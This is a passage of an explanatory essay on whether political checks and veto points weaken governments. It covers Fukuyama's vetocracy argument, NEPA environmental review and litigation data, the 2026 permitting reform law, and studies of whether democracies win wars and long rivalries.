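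What Fukuyama calls decay may also be reasonable disagreement, since voters may prefer inaction to any change on offer. Suppose 60% want to replace the tax code, but half of them want a flat tax, the other half want higher rates on the rich, and each half prefers the present code to the other's plan. Either plan would lose by 70 to 30, even in a country with no vetoes. The City Journal reviewer objects similarly to Fukuyama's "simple" bank law. Breaking up banks involves hard choices about how to divide them, and regulators took three years and nearly 1,000 pages to put into practice the short section of Dodd–Frank that limits banks' risky trading.

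Fukuyama partly answers this by citing the political scientist Morris Fiorina's evidence that American politicians and activists are far more polarised than the public, whose moderate majority is mostly unorganised. On some issues, then, a policy that most people would accept may never reach a vote. We would need polls about specific bills to tell these issues from real disagreements, because polls on whether something must be done cannot separate the two.

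Switzerland is an awkward case for anyone who blames political decay on the number of vetoes alone. It has two equal chambers, powerful regional governments and a national executive shared among the main parties, and 50,000 citizens can force a referendum on a new law. Yet in his talk with Myers, Fukuyama named it among the countries whose democracies work well, and he stressed how much citizens there trust their government. Trust may result partly from good government as well as contribute to it. Swiss parties also expect to govern together for years, which gives them a reason to cooperate, as in the repeated budget game that Tommasi and colleagues modelled. Even so, Swiss vetoes have blocked overdue change. The all-male electorate rejected votes for women in federal elections in 1959 and accepted them only in 1971.

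### Too few checks on the president

During Donald Trump's first term, The American Interest, a magazine that Fukuyama chaired, ran an essay crediting checks and balances with restraining some of the president's worst instincts, though its summary added that vetocracy would cause other problems in the long run. After Trump returned in 2025, his administration fired thousands of civil servants and closed whole agencies, and critics now complained that too little constrained him. In Quillette's *Social Trust Has Really Eroded* (2025), Fukuyama said that the democratic part of liberal democracy had defeated the liberal part, meaning the rule of law and constitutional limits on the executive.

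In *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done*, Fukuyama still wanted to reduce the number of veto points and give officials more authority. He thinks conservatives who complain that the bureaucracy is out of control have the problem backwards, because rules prevent officials from doing what elected politicians ask. In the *Jacobin* interview *Francis Fukuyama* (2026), he argued that decades of suspicion of the state, on the left as well as the right, had helped cause the crisis.

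Fukuyama's 2014 essay contains an early version of this link. He wrote that vetocracy described only part of the American system, because Congress also gave the military, the intelligence agencies and others wide powers with little accountability. Latin American countries, he added, had often escaped gridlock by granting presidents emergency powers, which led to other abuses. He expected Republicans in Congress to resist giving President Obama more authority, so he did not predict the same for the United States.

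A state can be both weak and unrestrained. Capacity is the ability to carry out tasks, and restraint is what stops a ruler from misusing power. A president needs little capacity to fire a department's staff, but a great deal to build a railway. Fukuyama and Myers discussed the example of Nigeria, where a small elite shared out vast oil revenues while the state electricity company could not keep the lights on. Sitaraman (2025), in *The Secular Decline of the American State*, argues that the power to act comes before the need to restrain it, since a state without power needs no restraint. But a state that loses its ability to provide services can still have soldiers and prosecutors, so it still needs restraint.

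Some of the new measures weakened both at once. Persuasion's *Making the World Safe for Criminals* describes an administration that is open about its own corruption and has fired inspectors general, the officials who look for fraud and waste inside agencies. In The UnPopulist's *Authoritarianism with American Characteristics* (2026), a panel transcript, Fukuyama described a directive requiring a political appointee to approve every federal grant, including those for medical research. The directive gives the president's allies a new veto over officials' work without limiting the president.

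Another panellist, the journalist Adam Serwer, said that Congress was willingly giving up its power to Trump. In Tsebelis's terms, a president absorbs a Congress whose majority shares his aims. Polarisation can therefore produce deadlock when the parties share power and weak oversight when one party holds it all. Courts and states may still resist. Serwer pointed to Trump's many defeats in lower courts, and Fukuyama noted that local authorities run American elections.

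The economist Tyler Cowen, Fukuyama's opponent in the UnPopulist debate, said he had lately been wishing for more gridlock. He also doubted Fukuyama's diagnosis of decay, because the government had helped deliver Covid vaccines within about a year and most states were better run than 40 or 50 years ago. Fukuyama replied that such successes came from going around the normal rules, and that a government cannot rely on exceptions to function.

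On the 2026 panel, Fukuyama said Trump's successor would have to decide which of the new powers to keep. He wants more concentrated authority for planning infrastructure, and he thinks it was too hard to dismiss officials who performed badly. But he opposes Schedule P/C, Trump's plan to make it much easier to dismiss civil servants, because he expects the administration to replace tens of thousands of them with political appointees. The job protections that make it hard for a good manager to dismiss incompetent officials also protect competent ones from a vindictive president. Weakening those protections safely would require someone other than the president to judge whether a dismissal was about performance, which would add another check.

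## Environmental review, lawsuits and the cost of building

Some of the vetoes Fukuyama complains about matter only after Congress has agreed to something, when an agency or a company tries to build it. Critics most often blame the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their actions before they act. Approving a private project counts as an action, so a company that wants to run a pipeline across federal land usually needs a NEPA review. NEPA does not prohibit environmental damage. An agency that finds a road will destroy a wetland can still build the road under NEPA, once it has described the damage properly.

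### How a review works

Routine work, such as resurfacing a car park, usually falls under a categorical exclusion. The agency has already decided that this kind of work does no significant harm, so it requires little paperwork. If the agency is unsure about a project's effects, it writes an environmental assessment, which ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to study the project further. If it expects significant effects, it must write an environmental impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, has estimated that exclusions make up about 95% of reviews and impact statements less than 1%.

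An impact statement often takes years. The agency announces the project and asks the public what to study. It then compares the project with alternatives, including doing nothing. For decades agencies also had to publish a draft, collect comments and answer them in a final version before approving the project. The Council found that statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, with a median of about three and a half.

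People harmed by the decision can then sue. The judge rules on whether the agency looked hard enough at the project's effects, not on whether the project is a good idea. If the study has gaps, the judge can send it back to the agency (a remand). Until December 2026, a judge could also cancel the approval (vacatur) or issue an injunction stopping work while the agency fixed the study.

Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, note that nobody mentioned court review of environmental studies when Congress debated NEPA. One congressman, William Harsha, warned that such a loose law would reach every agency and programme in the government. Judges soon proved him right by letting citizens enforce it. In three months of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements, most of them shorter than 15 pages. Between 2013 and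 2018, final statements averaged more than 600 pages, according to the Council on Environmental Quality.

### How a study can stop a project

A judge may fault an agency for leaving something out of a review, but hardly ever for putting too much in. Officials therefore have a reason to add studies that they don't expect to change any decision. Suppose that an extra study takes six months and cuts the chance of losing a lawsuit from 20% to 10%, and that losing would set the project back three years. On average the study saves a tenth of three years, or less than four months, so the project would be better off without it. The official in charge might order it anyway, because people would blame her for a defeat in court but not for a slow review. The threat of a lawsuit therefore also delays projects that nobody sues over, just as the threat of a veto can shape bills that a president signs.

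The delay caused by a lawsuit can make a project unprofitable even if the developer wins. Suppose a company plans a solar farm that will cost $300 million and be worth $360 million on the day it opens. It has spent $30 million on land, designs and studies when opponents sue. The case lasts four years, during which building costs rise by 3% a year, and the company's investors expect an 8% annual return. Even if the company wins every round, its expected gain falls from $60 million to about $11 million, ignoring the time that construction takes. If lawyers and leases cost another $4 million a year, the company would have done better never to start.

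Some companies will decide not to build because of the risk of a lawsuit. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues in *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* that developers cannot predict whether they will be sued, how long a suit will last or whether work will have to stop. They therefore pay more to borrow and drop projects that were only just worthwhile. Counts of lawsuits do not include these abandoned projects.

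A lawsuit is a veto point, although the people who sue are not veto players in Tsebelis's sense because they can only delay a project. A long enough delay works as a veto against a developer who is paying interest. A highway department can wait more easily, since taxpayers bear the cost.

In Bennon and Wilson's data, energy projects, which rely more on private money, got through their reviews faster than transport projects but faced more lawsuits, and developers cancelled more of them. They were also more likely to have been completed, so fewer were left neither built nor cancelled. Highway agencies may have longer reviews and fewer suits because they protect themselves by writing longer studies, but roads differ from wind farms in so many ways that the pattern is only weak evidence for this.

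### How often people sue

Estimates of how common NEPA lawsuits are differ mainly because researchers count different sets of decisions. Bennon and Wilson studied 355 large transport and energy projects with impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018, and found that 28% faced lawsuits before construction. Nearly nine in ten of those suits included a NEPA claim. Other researchers have counted all impact statements, including those for managing forests and grazing land, and found that about 16% end up in court. The legal scholars John Ruple and Kayla Race reviewed 1,499 court cases and found that roughly one in 450 NEPA decisions led to a lawsuit, counting categorical exclusions and environmental assessments as decisions. They concluded that the burden of litigation may be overstated.

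| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bennon and Wilson | Large energy and transport projects with an impact statement | 28% sued |
| Other counts | All impact statements | About 16% sued |
| Ruple and Race | All NEPA decisions | About 0.2% sued |
| Breakthrough Institute | Cases that reached an appeals court | Agencies won about 80% |

The first three results can all be true at once. Suppose agencies complete 10,000 reviews in a year, of which 50 are impact statements, and 20 of those 50 are for large energy and transport projects. Opponents sue over 6 of the 20 large projects, 2 of the other 30 statements and 12 of the remaining 9,950 reviews. The lawsuit rate is then 30% for large projects, 16% for all impact statements and 0.2% for all reviews. The lowest rate is the relevant one for judging whether NEPA overwhelms the government as a whole. But a campsite repair counts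 as much as a new power line in that rate, so it is weak evidence about whether the country can build power lines.

Litigation rates also vary among energy projects. Opponents sued over nearly two-thirds of the solar projects in Bennon and Wilson's data, half of the pipelines, 38% of the wind farms and 31% of the transmission lines. The solar figure doesn't apply to all solar farms, because most are on private land and need no federal review. Those that do need an impact statement are often very large plants on public desert, where conservationists have the most to object to. Still, the figures cast doubt on the assumption that NEPA suits mainly stop fossil fuels.

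The fourth row of the table comes from *Understanding NEPA Litigation* by the Breakthrough Institute, which favours technological answers to environmental problems. The institute examined 387 cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of the review and the end of the appeal. That period begins when the agency publishes its review, not when somebody sues, and work can continue during a case unless a judge stops it, so the figure is not quite the delay that a NEPA lawsuit causes, though people often cite it that way. The sample also leaves out suits that end in a lower court, which tend to be shorter, so the average is better evidence about the worst cases than about the typical one.

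Campaign groups and other non-profit organisations brought 72% of these cases. Ten groups filed two-thirds of the challenges to forest management and won 23% of them. The institute concludes that the suits mostly cause delay, since judges seldom make agencies change anything. A defender of NEPA could reply that agencies win because the fear of a lawsuit made them do the study properly, which is the purpose of the law.

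The agencies' success rate in court can't settle this, because judges rule on the environmental study rather than the project. A group can lose even if it was right about the damage, or win only because it found a gap in the paperwork. A check on documents may therefore stop good and bad projects at nearly the same rate, and in the screening model such a check is rarely worth adding.

### What highways cost

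Critics point to construction costs as well as lawsuits. In *Infrastructure Costs* (2023), the economist Leah Brooks and the law professor Zachary Liscow measured what American states spent on each new mile of interstate highway. Adjusted for inflation, spending per mile more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. Wages and the price of materials rose too little to explain the increase. Rising incomes and house prices could statistically account for about half of it, but the link between a state's income and its highway costs became much stronger after about 1970.

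Brooks and Liscow suggest that highway costs rose because of "citizen voice". From the late 1960s, new laws, court rulings and local campaigns gave people more ways to demand noise barriers, detours and extra bridges, and richer people could press those demands harder. The timing fits, but NEPA was introduced around the same time as many of the other changes, so the study cannot show how much of the increase was due to NEPA. Some of the extra money bought things that people valued. Earlier highways had cut through poor and often Black neighbourhoods whose residents had little power to object, and the cost per mile does not include what those residents lost.

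### The case against procedure

Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, criticized proceduralism more broadly in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). Proceduralism is the habit of controlling officials through required steps, documents and lawsuits instead of judging their results. Lawyers defend these steps as a way to make unelected officials legitimate and to stop industry from capturing them. Bagley doubts both claims. People may trust an agency more for doing its job well than for following a long procedure, and companies can afford lawyers who know how to use the procedures. The rules that environmentalists value as protection against bad officials can also obstruct agencies that want to limit pollution.

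The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson brought a similar argument to a wider public in *Abundance* (2025). They think American liberals have defended rules that prevent the country from building the homes, clean power and public transport that liberals want. One of their examples is California's high-speed railway. Voters approved money for it in 2008, but the environmental review, which began in 2012, was still unfinished in 2024. Klein and Thompson want voters to judge governments by what they deliver, and liberals to consider the burden each well-meant requirement adds to all the others.

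Some critics on the left argue that Klein and Thompson underrate corporate power, because developers and utilities can profit from scarcity whatever the rules are, and weaker rules would give them more freedom. Bagley's point about who can afford the lawyers partly answers this objection, since big companies also benefit from complicated rules. A harder problem is that Klein and Thompson mostly choose projects they consider worthwhile, so their examples cannot show how many harmful projects the same rules stopped.

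Writers at the Environmental Law Institute and Resources for the Future, two Washington research organisations, reply that NEPA is blamed for delays that have other causes. Agencies often use the NEPA review to coordinate their work under other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Water Act, so the time a review takes includes that work too. Reviews can also stall because an agency is short of staff, a state has not made its own decision, or the developer is redesigning the project or looking for money. All 355 projects in Bennon and Wilson's study had a finished impact statement, but fewer than half were built and operating when the study was completed. Lawsuits explain some of that gap, but 72% of the projects had no lawsuit before construction.

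The other reply is that nobody counts the harm that reviews prevent. If a planner moves a road away from a wetland because she knows she will have to describe the damage, there is no lawsuit or cancelled permit to record. A few cases are visible, though they don't show how often this happens. In the late 1990s, for example, comments on an environmental review of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory drew attention to the risk of wildfire, and staff cleared trees near stored radioactive waste before a fire burned across the site in 2000. Bennon and Wilson think having to study the damage probably leads agencies to do somewhat less of it, but they say that most of NEPA's costs and benefits are indirect and hard to trace to the law. Delays are easier to measure because they have dates, so research probably captures more of the costs than of the benefits.

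### The Supreme Court narrows the review

In 2021 a federal board approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah, after completing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval, partly because the board had not fully studied the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), all eight Supreme Court justices who took part voted to reverse the appeals court, three of them on narrower grounds.

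The majority held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects upstream or downstream of the one it is approving. It also told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" over what a study covers and how well it covers it. If judges forgive more omissions, officials have less reason to pad their studies. The environmental lawyer David Bookbinder adds in a memo, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), that courts had already grown reluctant to cancel permits over a weak review because they knew the agency would probably fix the study and reach the same decision.

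### The permitting law of 2026

Congress had been trying to speed up reviews for years. The Senate rejected one plan in 2022, and in 2023 Congress set deadlines of one year for an assessment and two for an impact statement. In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act 221 to 196, with 11 Democrats in favor. It would have barred judges from cancelling or halting projects over NEPA violations. According to the Associated Press' *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025), a wind industry group withdrew its support after a late change let the Trump administration keep blocking some offshore wind farms.

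Four senators, two from each party, then negotiated the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act and introduced it on 30 September 2026. The Senate passed it on 19 November by 62 votes to 33. The House followed on 1 December by 249 to 176, as Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* reported, and President Trump signed it two days later. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Senate's text, notes that the House rule allowed no amendments, so that text is what became law. (The firm gives the Senate vote as 63–32, but its own count by party adds up to 62 in favour.)

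| | Before | Under the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish a review | One year for an assessment, two for an impact statement | The same, with new deadlines for the steps before and after |
| Time to sue | Generally six years | 150 days after the approval |
| Who can sue | People harmed by the action, over any issue that someone raised in comments | People who allege direct harm, over issues they raised themselves |
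| Where the case starts | Usually a district court | A court of appeals |
| If the study is inadequate | Remand, vacatur or an injunction | Remand only, and the approval stays in force |

Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), another law firm's summary, says that agencies now generally have 60 days to tell applicants what their applications are missing. After the environmental document is issued, participating agencies have 90 days to decide on the remaining permits, and other agencies have 120. Developers can ask a court to enforce the deadlines. Bookbinder found unusual penalties in the October draft. The head of an agency that missed a deadline would not be allowed to travel more than 25 miles on official business until the agency finished the work, and senior career staff would have to spend at least half their week on it. He doubted these penalties were constitutional.

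Accounts differ on whether judges can still issue preliminary injunctions, which halt a project while a case continues, over NEPA violations. Bookbinder, writing about the October draft, said they no longer could. Greenberg Traurig, writing about the version that passed, says they can in limited circumstances, and only for as long as the agency needs to correct the study. Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026) also mentions limited exceptions.

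The law therefore still requires agencies to study a project's effects, but removes most of what made the review a veto point. A plaintiff who wins can get a better document, but usually cannot stop the project while the agency writes it. Bookbinder says that 150 days is long enough for anyone who has followed a review, and that the limits on remedies do the real damage. If a poor study carries no risk for the project, officials have a strong incentive to do as little as possible. Sankar (2026), of the legal group Earthjustice, argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that the law will be almost impossible to enforce against an agency acting in bad faith.

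Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's two Democratic authors, argued that faster decisions would also mean rejecting bad projects sooner. Utah Public Radio's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026) reports that his statement cited a Solar Energy Industries Association forecast that solar and wind would produce 37.4% of American electricity by 2035, compared with 19.6% under the old rules. The forecast comes from the industry that expects to benefit, and it depends on officials approving the projects.

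### Who opposed it, and how it passed

CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* lists trade unions, clean energy companies and fossil fuel groups among the bill's supporters. Many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it, as did most Democrats in Congress. Aaron Weiss of the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, told the Mountain West News Bureau that the law would cut communities out of decisions and make NEPA "toothless". Other opponents feared that the administration would use the faster process for oil and gas and keep obstructing wind and solar. Some Democrats wanted to wait until January, when their party would control both houses and could bargain for better terms. But Trump would still have held the veto, so they still could not have written the law alone.

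Fukuyama had expected reform to fail because it must pass through the same veto points that cause the trouble, but this large reform passed through them all. The sponsors needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and they got them by adding things each party wanted, much as adding tax relief broke the deadlock in the earlier housing subsidy example. Republicans got limits on lawsuits and easier permits for pipelines, while Democrats got federal help with the power lines that wind and solar farms need and a requirement that data centres pay more of what it costs to supply them. The SPEED Act offered Democrats less and never became law. The successful bargain took years, though, and the bill ran to more than 400 pages when its sponsors introduced it.

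The bargain also added checks on federal agencies. Its "project certainty" provisions limit their power to revoke or change permits already in force, except in cases such as fraud or an immediate threat to health or safety. This addresses the problem of the power station whose owners fear a future government will change the rules. Bookbinder considers the provisions the worst part of the bill because, in the version he read, a permit could never be made more protective, even if circumstances changed. An administration that approves a harmful project can also bind its successors to it.

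NEPA had always constrained approvals much more than refusals, since an official who never issues a permit has no project to study. Under the new law's "project parity" provisions, developers can sue if they believe discriminatory government policies are delaying their applications. A wind company could therefore sue the administration for refusing a permit or never deciding on one, but it would have to convince a judge that the delay was due to discrimination and not just a slow process.

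## Whether constrained democracies win wars and rivalries

If checks make states less competent, states whose leaders answer to voters, legislatures and courts should lose wars more often than states whose leaders face few constraints. A government that takes years to approve a railway should also do badly in war, when an enemy can exploit delays. Alexis de Tocqueville thought democracies decidedly worse than other governments at managing foreign affairs, and John F. Kennedy said that a democracy was at a disadvantage against a system built mainly for war.

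In studies covering two centuries of wars, democracies have won more often than other states, although researchers disagree about whether democracy is the reason. These studies test several checks at once, including elections, a free press and legislatures, so they do not isolate the effect of the number of veto players. For example, a British government with a secure majority may face no other veto player, yet voters can still dismiss it.

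### Who wins

Lake (1992), in *Powerful Pacifists*, reported that democracies usually beat autocracies. He counted a state as democratic if it scored 6 or more on the Polity index, which runs from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, repeated the count with newer data and found that democracies had won 23 of the 28 wars that had a winner (82%).

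Lake's explanation is that rulers whom nobody can control use the state to extract wealth from their subjects, which weakens the economy and gives them a reason to conquer more subjects. Desch answers that interest groups extract wealth too, and that Olson expected them to do the most damage in long-established democracies. Desch adds that countries may become rich before they become democratic.

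The most influential study is Reiter and Stam's (2002) *Democracies at War*. It counts each state in each war since 1815 as a separate case, 197 in all, and leaves out draws. The table shows how many ended in victory.

| | Started the war | Was attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 14 of 15 (93%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Mixed regimes | 21 of 36 (58%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Dictatorships | 21 of 35 (60%) | 16 of 47 (34%) |

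Reiter and Stam also controlled for military strength, allies, terrain and strategy, and democracies still did better. They credit leaders' fear of losing office and soldiers' willingness to act on their own initiative. They found no support for the idea that democracies win because they are richer, get more out of their economies or come to one another's aid.

### Choosing wars and fighting them

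Voters punish leaders who waste lives in a losing cause, so Reiter and Stam expect elected leaders to start only wars they are likely to win. For example, suppose a leader values victory at 1 and staying in office at 4. Defeat removes a democratic leader three times in four, but a dictator only one time in four. If p is the chance of victory and r is the chance of losing office after a defeat, the war is worth starting when

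p × 1 > (1 − p) × r × 4

The democratic leader starts a war only if the chance of victory is above 75%, and the dictator only if it is above 50%. If the chances of victory were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the democracy would win 87.5% of the wars it started and the dictatorship 75%.

Desch objects that a defeated dictator may lose his freedom or his life as well as his job. If the dictator in the example values survival at 12 instead of 4, he also needs a 75% chance of winning and is just as cautious. Desch adds that choosy democracies should start fewer wars, whereas scholars generally find them at least as prone to war as other states. In Reiter and Stam's data, democracies started 15 of their 34 wars and dictatorships 35 of their 82, almost the same share. In *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (2010), Reiter replies that defeat can be dangerous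 for elected leaders too. He cites Hein Goemans's finding that those who lose wars are more likely to lose office by illegal means, which can lead to prison, exile or death.

Choosing wars well also cannot explain the right-hand column of the table, because a country under attack has not chosen its war. Democracies' win rate was 33 percentage points higher than dictatorships' when they attacked and 29 points higher when they were attacked. When Desch re-ran Reiter and Stam's main statistical model, the effect of democracy was almost the same for attackers as for targets. Either democracies also fight better, or they have some other advantage that the model leaves out.

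Reiter and Stam argue that societies built on individual rights produce soldiers who take more initiative and officers who lead better. Desch thinks nationalism could also explain this. Revolutionary France fought with great energy, but so did Prussia and Spain when they helped defeat Napoleon, and neither was a democracy. Later research compared the casualties that armies inflicted and suffered in wars between several countries from 1816 to 1990, and found no advantage for democracies.

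Reiter also argues that elected leaders have better information. A free press and open debate can expose a bad plan before anyone acts on it. Officers promoted on merit who do not fear punishment are more willing to tell a leader that a war will go badly. But a government may have to plan an attack in secret, which shuts out people who might have spotted the mistake. Reiter calls this a real dilemma for his theory. He also concedes that civilian leaders sometimes accept their generals' advice uncritically, as he thinks Israel's did before it invaded Lebanon in 1982.

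Covert operations suggest how democracies act without public consent. According to Reiter and Stam, democracies acting in secret behave more like other states, undertaking doomed ventures and even attacking other democracies. In 1961, for example, the CIA landed Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and the Cuban army defeated them in about three days.

### How strong the evidence is

Desch mainly objects that most of the wars are unfair tests. The Second World War counts as a democratic victory, but about three-quarters of German casualties in the European war fell on the eastern front, against the Soviet Union. He therefore set aside wars in which a democracy won mainly through a stronger undemocratic ally, had more than twice its opponent's resources on two of three measures, or cared far more than its opponent about the outcome. He also excluded cases he thought the data sets misdescribed.

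He kept 21 of the 75 wars, and the more democratic side won 12 of them. He found only nine fair fights involving a state that was clearly a democracy, and democracies won six. With so few cases, an advantage is hard to detect unless it is very large. If the more democratic side had a 70% chance of winning each war, it would win 12 or fewer of 21 in about one sample in seven.

Desch's statistical test has the same problem. Using all 197 cases, he estimated the effect of one extra point on the Polity scale at 0.036, with a standard error of 0.014. An estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, to be statistically significant. When he kept only the 34 cases he considered fair, the estimate was still 0.036, but with fewer cases the standard error rose to 0.031, so the effect was no longer statistically significant. Reiter and Stam similarly complained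 in their reply that cutting so many cases had skewed the results. Desch answered them and two other sets of critics in *Democracy and Victory: Fair Fights or Food Fights?* (2003).

Desch also calculated that democracy had one of the smallest effects of any factor in the model, at 0.027 per unit for states that started wars, against 1.475 for military capabilities. But one unit of democracy is a single step on a 21-point scale, while one unit of capabilities is the difference between having none of the combatants' combined strength and having all of it. By these figures, ten points of democracy help about as much as an extra 18 percentage points of combined strength, which is a substantial advantage.

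His argument about common causes is harder to answer. Wealth, education, secure borders and strong allies make a country more likely both to become democratic and to win wars. Britain won 35 of about 43 wars after 1648, many of them long before most of its people could vote, while France won 18 of 31. Britain, Israel and the United States account for three-quarters of the victories by the most democratic states in Reiter and Stam's data, so the result may owe much to the peculiarities of those three countries.

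Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, kept Reiter and Stam's approach but classified the wars differently. He counted draws as an outcome and separated states that joined a war later from those that started it or were attacked at the beginning. A state that joins late can first see who is winning, so its success is weaker evidence of how well it judges risk. Once he included draws, democracies no longer had a statistically significant advantage, whether they had started the war or been attacked.

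Democracies started so few wars that reclassifying a handful can change their win rate. Suppose we follow Desch in not counting Israel's wars of 1956 and 1982 as victories, and add Vietnam as a war that the United States started and did not win. Democracies' win rate in wars they started then falls from 14 in 15 (93%) to 12 in 16 (75%). A fair comparison with other regimes would mean reconsidering their victories too. Reiter points out that requiring a victory to bring lasting strategic benefits would also turn many of Nazi Germany's conquests into defeats.

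Vietnam is also a problem for the argument that democracies choose wars they expect to win. Downes concludes that Lyndon Johnson's officials expected a costly stalemate when they escalated the war. Johnson went ahead partly because he feared that withdrawal would cause a backlash and destroy his domestic programme, so public accountability pushed him towards a war he did not expect to win. Reiter regards the case as an exception and notes that his theory allows leaders to take greater risks when a war is popular. This is reasonable, but a theory that allows for both caution and recklessness in popular wars is harder to test.

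Biddle and Long (2004), in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, found that better human capital (roughly, people's education and skills), good relations between soldiers and civilian leaders, and Western culture largely accounted for the democratic advantage. Democracy still helps win wars indirectly if it gives a country better-educated soldiers and officers who trust their government, but it may add nothing if rich Western countries had these traits for other reasons.

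### Rulers who fear their own armies

The steps an autocrat takes to keep his generals from overthrowing him, which scholars call coup-proofing, can badly weaken his army. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes four of the most damaging: promoting officers for loyalty instead of skill, restricting training, keeping decisions at the top, and preventing units from sharing information. Each makes it harder for officers to plot against the ruler, but also to fight a war.

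Talmadge compares armies that fought in the same war. South Vietnam's rulers feared coups and often used their best troops to guard against them, while North Vietnam's leaders trusted their army and fought much more effectively. Iraq fought poorly against Iran in the early 1980s despite its modern weapons. After serious defeats, Saddam Hussein gave selected units better training and more freedom to act, and in 1988 they won a series of battles.

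These comparisons count against the simple claim that democracies fight better, since North Vietnam was a dictatorship. They also complicate the argument about removal. An autocrat who fears losing power in a coup weakens his army. Elected leaders also fear losing power, but they don't have the same reason to distrust their officers, because generals in an established democracy seldom decide who governs.

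*Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, by Narang and Talmadge, found that the larger a military's role in internal affairs, the more likely its country was to lose a war, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*. This broader evidence is weaker than Talmadge's comparisons because countries that use soldiers at home often have other troubles that could contribute to defeat.

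Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows how an unchecked leader can make a large mistake. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues (2022) examined the first five months in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, a report for a British defence research institute. Russia planned to overrun the country in about ten days and annex it by August. Even some senior staff officers learned of the plan only days before the attack, and many units received their orders only hours in advance. The secrecy helped to achieve surprise, but it meant few people could point out that Ukrainians would resist or that the troops were unprepared.

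Russian forces had left the area around Kyiv by early April 2022. By mid-2025 the British government estimated that Russia had suffered about a million killed and wounded. President Putin remained in office and kept his defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, until May 2024. Russia learned from some of its early mistakes, so its army was still able to adapt under unchecked rule.

Debate does not always prevent such mistakes in a democracy. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 on the basis of claims about weapons that did not exist, after months of public argument and a vote in Congress. But the consequences for its leaders were different. President Bush's party lost both houses of Congress in the November 2006 elections, and the next day he announced that his defence secretary was leaving. Elections may do less to prevent foolish wars than to limit how long a government can keep fighting them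 badly.

### Credit and long rivalries

A government's success in a long war also depends on whether it can borrow. English kings before 1688 sometimes forced their subjects to lend and then paid late or not at all, so lenders charged them higher interest or refused to lend. The revolution of 1688 gave Parliament control over taxes and over changes to the terms of loans. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that this veto made the Crown's promises to repay believable.

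By their figures, English government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while England was at war with France. The interest rate on government loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. At 3%, £1 million a year in tax revenue covered the interest on about £33 million of debt, compared with about £7 million at 14%. France had more people and a larger economy, but its kings defaulted repeatedly and paid more to borrow. By 1789 their debts had forced Louis XVI to call a national assembly that he could not control.

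Kenneth Schultz and Weingast extend the argument to rivalries in general, including the Cold War, in *Limited Governments, Powerful States* (1998) and later work. A state that can spread the cost of a long contest over many years by borrowing can spend more each year without taxing its economy too heavily. This advantage depends on a veto, because lenders need to know that the ruler cannot cancel the debt alone.

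The evidence that constitutional limits on the Crown helped Britain borrow is disputed. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British interest rates stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688, and moved with wars more than with constitutional reforms. David Stasavage argues that Parliament protected lenders mainly when they had influence over the party in power. On his account, a veto makes a government's promises credible only if the person holding it wants the government to keep them.

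Matthew Kroenig makes the broadest case for democracies in *The Return of Great Power Rivalry* (2020). He follows rivalries between more open states and autocracies from ancient Athens and Persia to the United States and the Soviet Union. He argues that open states grow richer, borrow more easily, make more reliable allies and build better armed forces, although autocrats can act faster and more boldly. His comparison depends partly on which rivalries he includes and which states he counts as democratic. Rome and Venice were republics ruled largely by a small elite, and democratic Athens lost its long war with Sparta.

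China is the obvious counter-example today. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Western democracies are actually pretty good at war*, dismisses the general idea of an authoritarian advantage as hype but makes an exception for China. China opened its first modern high-speed railway in 2008, the year Californians voted to build one, and had about 48,000 kilometres of high-speed lines by the end of 2024. That year Chinese yards built more than half the world's commercial ships by tonnage, while American yards built about 0.1%. Being able to replace ships faster would be a great advantage in a long naval war.

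The largest shipbuilding nations after China are South Korea and Japan, both democracies. Spain, another democracy, has Europe's longest high-speed rail network and built it fairly cheaply. So elections and free debate don't prevent a country from building quickly, though the American combination of lawsuits, long reviews and permits spread across many agencies may. Dan Wang's *Breakneck* (2025) similarly contrasts China's "engineering state" with America's "lawyerly society".

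Wang also notes that the officials who build railways quickly can impose a bad policy just as quickly. The one-child policy lasted from about 1980 to 2015, and China's population has been shrinking since 2022. The Great Leap Forward of 1958–1962 caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people. The screening model predicts this pattern for a system with few checks. Which system wins a rivalry depends on whether the successes outweigh the disasters, and China's rivalry with the United States has not lasted long enough to show whether they do.

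### Removing leaders and vetoing their measures

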